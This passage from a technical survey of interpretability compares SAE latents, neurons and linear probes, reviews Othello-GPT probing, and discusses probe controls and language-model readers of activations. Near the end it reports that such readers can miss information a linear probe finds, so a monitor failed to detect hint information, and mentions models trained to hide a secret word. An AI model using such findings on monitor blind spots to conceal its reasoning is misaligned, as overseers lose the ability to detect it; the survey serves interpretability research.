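The training loss makes another assumption by treating each token, or each patch of an image, separately, so shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this helps explain why latents in image models are often inactive on patches in the middle of the object they seem to detect. They added a term to the loss that encourages neighbouring patches to use similar latents. On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery of the concepts in 288 of 300 settings. With a real image model, the latents matched concepts better but the reconstructions were less accurate.

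### The linear and nonlinear parts of the error

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and what it leaves out might show whether the network stores some information in a form that directions can't capture. Engels and colleagues studied the error e = h − ĥ in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

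e = Bh + (e − Bh)

If the network stores a feature along a direction and the SAE has no latent for it, the feature's contribution stays in the error e. A linear map can often predict that contribution from h, so the missing latent would add to the linear part of the error, Bh. The remainder, e − Bh, is the nonlinear part.

The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often around half. Larger SAEs had less linear error, as expected if they learn features that smaller ones miss. But in the middle layers, SAEs with similar sparsity had about the same amount of nonlinear error across a wide range of sizes. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger will not remove the nonlinear error.

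Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable by an automated score. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered directions. Each part increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions.

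The nonlinear error can come from the encoder's mistakes as well as from nonlinear codes in the network. In the three-direction example, the ReLU SAE reconstructs feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone with no error. When both are on, it returns half the activation, so the error is 0.5h. A linear function that is zero for each feature alone would also be zero for both together, so the error is nonlinear even though the network stores all three features linearly.

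Engels and colleagues searched for better latent values than the encoder's, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If their search came close to the best values, the encoder's mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause of that error in the SAEs they studied. The cause could still be a poor dictionary, dense activity that no sparse code describes well, or codes that really are nonlinear, and we cannot tell which from the size of the error.

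### Different runs find different dictionaries

More than one dictionary may reconstruct the same activations well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

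SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP output of the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Training more SAEs slowly increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE still had none in any of the other eight. SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less, though longer training increased agreement. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement.

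Some of the latents that appeared in only one SAE were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent would be active. The nearest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A latent with a clear explanation may therefore not appear in another run.

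Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn mostly different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations nearly as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, but only 2% of its latents had a close match in the larger run. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the remaining disagreement may not be due to the amount of data, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs disagreed even when trained on identical data.

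Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. Neither condition is safe to assume. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss has many local optima. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every text with a unit of cat also had a unit of happy, the data would contain only multiples of (1.6, 0.8). One latent along that direction would reconstruct the data perfectly, with fewer active latents than the two true features would use.

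Groups of latents may be more stable than individual ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and co-authors, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features stayed similar even between different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and co-authors, who found that latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that reappeared across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore learn the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

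### Which level a claim about an SAE belongs to

A researcher who uses a decoder direction on its own is making a linear claim. Steering a model by adding a multiple of a decoder column is the same operation as adding a difference of means, and the same tests apply. The SAE is only the source of the vector. The effect of adding the vector doesn't depend on whether another SAE would find it, but the justification for calling it "the model's direction for honesty" does.

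To read a feature linearly, it is better to start with the encoder row than the decoder column. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a feature's reading and writing vectors can be almost perpendicular even when linear recovery works well. They have to be nearly the same only if both have lengths close to 1.

A latent's value is a nonlinear function of the activation. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, "this latent is active on legal text" means that one projection of the activation exceeds a threshold on legal text, so the claim still belongs to the linear level. A claim about how strongly the latent is active also depends on the nonlinearity. For a TopK latent, both claims depend on k and on the other latents in the dictionary, so changing either could change the latent's value for the same activation. Ablating a latent mixes the levels because it subtracts a fixed direction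 scaled by a value that the nonlinear encoder computes.

A claim about a group of latents can be linear or nonlinear. A claim about the subspace spanned by their decoder directions is linear, and the evidence on reproducibility supports such claims more than claims about individual latents. A claim about a weighted sum of their values is nonlinear. Researchers often call such a sum a linear probe on the latents, but as a function of h it is a neural network with one hidden layer. In the two-bit network, for example, latents equal to ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) would sum to a XOR b, just as the two hidden units did. The success of a linear probe on latents therefore doesn't show that a concept is linear in h unless a linear probe on h also succeeds.

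## Comparing neurons, linear directions and autoencoder latents on the same task

No level of representation is best for every purpose. MLP hidden units have matched SAE latents at isolating the part of a network responsible for one behaviour. Directions trained on labelled examples have done best at detecting a known concept and at locating a variable. For steering, ordinary prompting has beaten the methods that edit activations. Latents are most convenient when a researcher doesn't know which concepts to look for, because SAEs are trained without labels. Some earlier comparisons made latents look better, partly because they also varied things other than the level of representation.

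### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Suppose latents from the residual stream turn out to be easier to describe than MLP hidden units. The latents may be better units, or the residual stream may carry information that is easier to describe. To compare levels, a researcher needs to keep everything else the same:

- The site. Both kinds of unit should come from the same layer, component and token position.
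- The data. Both should use the same inputs for finding units and the same held-out inputs for testing them.
- The number of units. A larger set usually preserves more of the network's behaviour, so 200 neurons should face 200 latents.
- The selection method. A ranking method that works better for latents than for neurons will make neurons look worse than they are.
- The effort. Simple baselines deserve as much tuning as the new method.

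It also helps to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the score is just as high, it is not evidence of learned features.

### Are latents easier to describe than neurons?

The best-known early comparison is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper trained an SAE with about a million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from March 2024, then compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP hidden units.

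Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation for each latent or neuron and used it to predict activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher when Opus rated how well each explanation fitted the text that activated the latent or neuron, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most were not simply copies of neurons.

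However, the latents and hidden units came from different sites. The 0-to-3 rating also covered only text that activated the unit, so a latent's score did not fall if it failed to activate on other examples of its concept. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error was harder to measure. They also did not repeat the comparison on a random network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why a control with random weights matters. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. To score an explanation, they marked tokens in a text, sometimes where the latent was active and sometimes where it was not, and asked the language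 model which markings were correct. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.

A likely reason is that even a random network gives a word the same embedding each time it appears. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, scores fell nearly to chance.

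The latents did differ in how many distinct tokens they responded to. Most latents in random networks responded to one or a few at every depth, while latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The explanation scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models than in larger ones, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers.

Some Claude 3 Sonnet latents could not be explained by any single word, such as one that responded to many kinds of programming error. But a high average score doesn't show that most latents are like this. A stronger comparison would score latents and neurons in both a trained and a random network, and check which gained more from training.

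### How many units does a behaviour need?

A unit can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it, so Arora and colleagues compared levels by the number of units needed to preserve subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a benchmark from Marks and co-authors with four sentence templates. The simplest tests whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". The others add a phrase or clause, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence is paired with another in which the relevant noun changes between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per template to find units and 40 to test them.

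The score m is the difference between the model's logits (its raw scores) for the correct and incorrect verb. To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all units averaged. They then did the reverse, averaging the units inside the circuit and leaving the rest alone. The same formula gives a number they call completeness, which should be close to 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything averaged, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

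Testing every possible circuit is infeasible, so they estimated each unit's effect on m and kept the units with the largest effects. They first used integrated gradients, a common method that moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original. It averages the gradient of m over these steps and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. This ranking produced the hundredfold difference between hidden units and MLP output coordinates mentioned earlier, but circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

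Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP computes gradients as if the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation and part of the activation function were constants. It also halves the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same input, because multiplying the input by the gradient would otherwise count the effect twice. For example, x² equals 9 when x is 3, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. These changes affect only the ranking, and the final test still uses the original model.

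With RelP, about 200 hidden units (counting a unit separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved results only slightly for latents on the MLP output and not at all for latents on the residual stream, so the gap between neurons and latents closed. Much of the latents' earlier advantage had therefore come from the ranking method.

The hidden units also gave small circuits when the ranking used no partner sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, their circuits were again far smaller than those of output coordinates and close in size to those of SAE latents. The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct could join the circuit as a single node, even though this error is a whole vector. Still, subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and neurons may do worse on others.

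### Why the choice of site made neurons look worse

Earlier circuit studies had used MLP output coordinates as their neuron baseline. Unlike the hidden units, these have no privileged basis.

The MLP block's equation shows why circuits are larger when they are built from output coordinates instead of hidden units. The output is W₂a + b₂, so hidden unit i adds its activation times column i of W₂. If that column is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the activation is 2, the unit adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output. A circuit of hidden units can preserve this contribution by including one unit, while a circuit of output coordinates has to include all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, one hidden unit can contribute to as many as 4,096 output coordinates.

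The estimated effects on subject-verb agreement fit this explanation. They varied more and reached more extreme values across hidden units than across output coordinates, so a few hidden units could account for more of the total effect. The most important hidden units were also spread across the network's layers, while the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

Comparing latents with output coordinates is still a reasonable way to test whether an SAE found better axes for the MLP output. But a researcher deciding whether to train an SAE should compare its latents with the best units the network already has, which here are the hidden units.

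### Neurons in a two-step question

Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons behind intermediate steps of reasoning. They put 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A model might answer this by first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Lindsey and co-authors had found evidence of these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that approximate the MLP blocks.

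For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 hidden units. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

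Changing the activation of one particular hidden unit in the "say a capital" group could by itself switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions.

Individual neurons can represent intermediate steps, at least on this task, without a learned dictionary. The weakness is that people chose the 23 units by hand and left out 234 others. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

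### Reading a labelled concept

If a researcher already has labelled examples, the simplest approach is to train a linear probe on the activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could improve on such probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream at the last token.

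The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the activation vector directly. They included logistic regression and several nonlinear methods, such as a small MLP and boosted decision trees.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. This avoided the unfair advantage SAE probes would have had if the researchers had tried many SAEs and reported the best test result. They ran the procedure once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, it chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce or the classes unbalanced. SAE probes also did no better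 than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, so changing the threshold could not have solved the problem.

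The strength of the baseline also affected the result. Bricken and co-authors had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once they added a baseline that learned which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%.

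Latents were more useful for inspecting data. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Latents also often come with ready-made descriptions, and they can split what a probe has learned into separate features.

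These results favour linear probes on the original activations for most labelled concepts. But they come from fixed datasets, so they don't show whether a linear or nonlinear probe would better monitor a deployed model. The tests with changed inputs come closest to deployment, but they covered only eight datasets.

### Locating a variable

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares neurons, linear directions and autoencoder latents by intervention. It replaces selected parts of an activation with their values from a second input, and counts how often the output changes as expected under a hypothesised algorithm.

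For neurons and SAE latents, they trained a mask to choose which units to replace, using the same objective for both. For linear directions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace in which replacements have the predicted effect. They also tried replacing the whole vector.

Later that year, a public competition based on the benchmark produced a nonlinear version of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The first two variables come from multiple-choice questions, and the other three from questions about cities.

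| Variable | Whole vector | SAE latents | Residual coordinates | DAS | Nonlinear DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 46 | 58 | 66 | 77 | 81 |
| The answer itself | 77 | 80 | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Continent | 53 | 64 | 68 | 75 | 83 |
| Country | 47 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 70 |
| Language | 47 | 55 | 58 | 63 | 72 |

DAS did better than residual coordinates, which did better than latents. The main exception across the benchmark was a variable for carrying the one when adding, on which every method did poorly. DAS had an advantage because it could learn new directions for each variable, whereas a mask can only choose among existing units. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper bound for methods that find their units without labels.

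Residual coordinates did better than latents, although there is no strong reason to expect individual coordinates to align with concepts. This may be because the score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask keeps, so a large set of them could capture most of a subspace. The result therefore doesn't show that a few residual coordinates store the variable.

Each of the five methods scored 99% or 100% on the answer itself at its best layer, so the differences between their layer-averaged scores in that row come from the other layers.

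Nonlinear DAS raised the scores for cities by 8 to 12 points, but this is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. The method used an extra MLP only during training, so the gain may partly reflect better training. A simpler variant without the MLP did about as well. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls.

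### Steering

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model include a chosen concept, such as baseball, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 for any of them makes the score 0. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and SAE latents did worse than several simple baselines.

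Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. *AxBench* relied on automatically generated descriptions of latents. They instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After filtering for latents that seemed likely to affect the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site.

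To steer, they fixed one latent's value at every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This is equivalent to adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction. At several of the sites, the scores were close to those *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting still scored higher overall, although the two methods were nearly equal on the rating for including the concept.

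Besides using new labels, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent, where *AxBench* had used the same strength for all. They also selected promising latents, which steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions. The LoRA scores came from the original benchmark and its concepts. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. The study shows that well-chosen latents can steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but it doesn't establish that they steer as well as LoRA on the same concepts.

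## When a linear probe fails: nonlinear probes and their controls

If a linear probe can't find a variable, the network may not compute it, may store it in a nonlinear code, or may store a slightly different variable linearly. A more flexible probe can detect a nonlinear code, but it may also compute a variable that the network doesn't. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on a board game. Researchers first concluded that it stored the board nonlinearly, but a year later others found a linear code by changing the probe's labels.

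### Probing for the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the squares played, in order, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. For a second model, they removed every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

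To find out whether the model computes the state of the board, they trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error across all layers.

| Probe | Randomised network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer MLP | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The randomised network is the control. Its activations retain some information about the moves, but adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the error by only about one percentage point. A probe of this size therefore can't compute the board from random activations. The same probe made almost no errors on the trained network, so training must have made the board much easier to decode. The linear probe improved far less between the randomised and trained networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the board had no simple linear representation.

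### How new labels made the code linear

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means occupied by the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network. When the probes predicted colours instead, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear probe 98.7%.

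The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, but the conversion is nonlinear. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product s × t.

| Player to move | Disc | s | t | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
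| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores s along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can read s, but no linear probe can read the colour, because it depends on whether s and t share a sign. This is the XOR problem again, which a probe with two hidden ReLU units can solve.

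This also explains why the linear colour probe scored about 75%. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about three-quarters of the time.

Relative labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's. One of their controls, a linear probe on a randomised network, is weak. It scored only 34–37%, worse than always answering "empty", so it may have been poorly fitted.

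Both teams tested whether the network uses the board by editing its activations. Li's team used gradient descent to change an activation until their nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour. Nanda's team added the "mine" or "yours" direction. Both compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the nonlinear method and 0.10 with the linear one. The linear code was therefore enough both to read the board and to control the predictions.

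The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler circuits for nearly full boards, although editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions at that stage.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

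A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the answer is easy to get from the input. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the best score from a simple description of the input, chosen by the researcher. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

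(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board exactly. For the floor, Garg used three descriptions of the moves, each adding to the one before:

- the number of moves so far and the square's position, which gave an accuracy of 0.62
- whether either player had used the square in the last four moves, and how far it was from the latest one, which raised the accuracy to 0.66
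- whether anyone had ever played on the square, who did and how long ago, which raised it to about 0.80

The last description is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Any room for improvement over it must come from flips. Garg then trained new probes on the same Othello-GPT model.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
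| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Nonlinear | 0.985 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear colour probe's accuracy of 0.745 is no evidence that the network computes flips, because a baseline that ignores flips did better. That baseline used boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, but even a linear classifier given the baseline's inputs reached 0.76. The linear probe for relative labels recovered 92% of the headroom, which is good evidence that the network does compute flips.

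The 45% for the nonlinear colour probe understates what the activations contain. Combining the linear probe's relative labels with whose turn it is gives the colours with the same 98.6% accuracy. Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than the original studies used, so the 45% partly measures how well the probe learned to convert relative labels into colours.

The 2022 paper's central claim, that the network computes the state of the board and that its predictions depend on it, therefore still holds. The claim that the board is encoded nonlinearly is true only for the colour labels. The 92% also depends on the chosen floor, and Garg notes that a description that roughly approximated flips would raise the floor and lower the 92%.

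The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg also trained transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies, then probed them for the studies' combined precision. On a noisier set of studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The inputs had become less informative, but the network was using them about as well as before, so the lower R² didn't indicate a worse representation.

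Garg applied floors to three well-known claims about language models too, using only the spelling or wording of the input:

- Probes on two Llama 2 models predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.88 and 0.91, well above a floor of 0.61. For places in New York City they scored 0.22 and 0.36, against a floor of 0.33, because names often include a borough or a number.
- Probes for true statements, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. The floor was 49%, so wording doesn't explain the result.
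- Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 94–98%, but wording alone gave 92–98%. Language models had written these conversations to reveal the attribute, so the scores can't show whether the model forms its own picture of the user.

### How flexible should a probe be?

A floor measures how well a probe can do from the input alone, but the probe may also learn the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

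For example, a linear probe might score 92% on the real task and 60% on the control, while an MLP probe scores 96% and 90%. The MLP is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 6 points, compared with 32 for the linear probe. On Hewitt and Liang's view, the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about the network, because the MLP could have got much of its score by memorising.

Pimentel and co-authors argued in 2020 that researchers should use the strongest probe they can. If the question is how much information an activation h carries about a variable T, any probe gives a lower bound:

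information ≥ H(T) − L

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T and L is the probe's average loss on new data, both in bits. A stronger probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. In the two-bit network, a XOR b has one bit of uncertainty. The best logistic regression can only give each answer a probability of 50%, so its loss is one bit and the bound is zero. A two-layer probe can predict XOR perfectly, so the bound is one bit, which is the correct value. The bound still holds if the probe learns the task itself, because a probe can't extract information that isn't there.

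Pimentel and co-authors recognised that this argument has an awkward consequence. Processing an input can't add information about T, so a network's activations never carry more of it than the input did. In Othello, a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves, or from any random network that preserved them, so its success wouldn't be evidence of what the trained network had learned. Defenders of limited probes can therefore reply that they want to know how accessible the information is, because training can change that.

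Two definitions of "accessible" appeared in 2020. Xu and co-authors defined usable information as the amount by which access to the activation reduces the loss of the best probe in a chosen family. For linear probes, the two-bit network has no usable information about XOR before the MLP block and one bit after it, although the total information is one bit at both sites. Usable information can therefore increase as a network computes. The amount depends on which family the researcher chooses, as does any claim about a level of representation.

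Voita and Titov instead scored probes by description length, the total number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender trains a probe on the first few labels, uses its predictions to compress the next batch, adds that batch to the training data and repeats. A probe that learns from 50 examples gives a shorter description than one that needs 5,000, even if both end up equally accurate. Random labels take many more bits than real ones. This method avoids picking one fixed limit on the probe's size, but the score still depends on the probe's design and the amount of data.

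These measures complement the randomised network but don't replace it. A control task with random labels detects memorising, but the main risk in Othello is that the probe computes the flips itself, which a probe that is bad at memorising could still do. The randomised network tests for this more directly, but only if its activations keep the moves in a form the probe can use. Similar concerns apply to the flexible maps that some researchers use when they swap activations between inputs.

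### Language models as probes

The most flexible readouts in use are language models that describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations and presents this decoder as a more expressive kind of probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025) similarly inserts activation vectors into a prompt at placeholder tokens, next to a question about them. The answer is a nonlinear function of the activation, but it also depends on the question and on what the reading model learned in training.

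Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain activations without starting from a question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation ĥ. They train the pair with reinforcement learning to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². In the Claude models they studied, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance. Like an SAE, the method needs no labelled concepts, but its output is already in words.

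These readers need a baseline as much as any other probe, and the obvious one is a language model given the input text and the question but no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this baseline on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the LatentQA method both averaged 64%. With a Ministral model, the baseline averaged 68% and LatentQA 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the tasks. A reader can therefore do well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, a problem known as text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full input would probably do well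 on their tests of known information, and they use those tests mainly to compare autoencoders.

A better test uses facts that only the network under study has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies and used a LatentQA reader to answer questions about the people in them. When names matched stereotypes about nationality, the reader gave the right country 72% of the time. Shuffling the attributes cut this to 3%, and also making up the names and attributes cut it to zero. In a reversed test, only the reader was trained on the facts, yet it got 12–45% of the answers right, depending on the attribute. Some of those could be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

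The results are evidence that these readers rely heavily on their own knowledge, but don't show that the activations clearly contained the answers. A linear probe scored only 18–38% in a related test. The experiments also used small models and early methods.

The opposite control keeps the text the same and changes the network. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Given the same prompt, three versions of one base model led the same reader to three different answers. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was identical. In a related check, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of three words from an analogy into one vector, and the reader often named the fourth word. This happened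 even for analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer.

Editing a description can test whether what it describes affects the network's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, often to "mouse" or "house".

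Even so, the descriptions contain many false statements, often invented details of the input such as a quotation that isn't there. The autoencoders are more reliable about general themes and about claims that recur at several tokens. Readers that answer questions have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among them, and reports that improved training made the readers easier to use but only slightly more capable.

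A more flexible method can still miss information that a linear probe finds. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested natural language autoencoders, an activation oracle and the logit lens on activations from which a linear probe could read information about a hint. None produced text that let a monitor detect that information. The texts that different methods produced for the same activation also shared only 9–25% of their concepts, after correcting for the overlap expected from shuffled texts. A linear probe is trained on labels for one variable, whereas a general method's training may have done little to reward mentioning that variable.

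In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that tools for doing so are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It is pursuing them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For now, a text description is most useful as a source of hypotheses to check with a targeted probe or an intervention.

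### What to try, in order

When a linear probe fails, it makes sense to start with the explanations that need the least flexible functions:

1. **Relabel the variable.** Look for something else that changes its meaning, such as whose turn it is. Train a separate linear probe for each case. If these succeed where a single probe fails, look for a relative label that works in every case, and test it on inputs that played no part in choosing it.
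2. **Try a linear probe with several outputs.** One number may not be enough. For the month of the year, for example, a probe could predict the two coordinates of a point on a circle.
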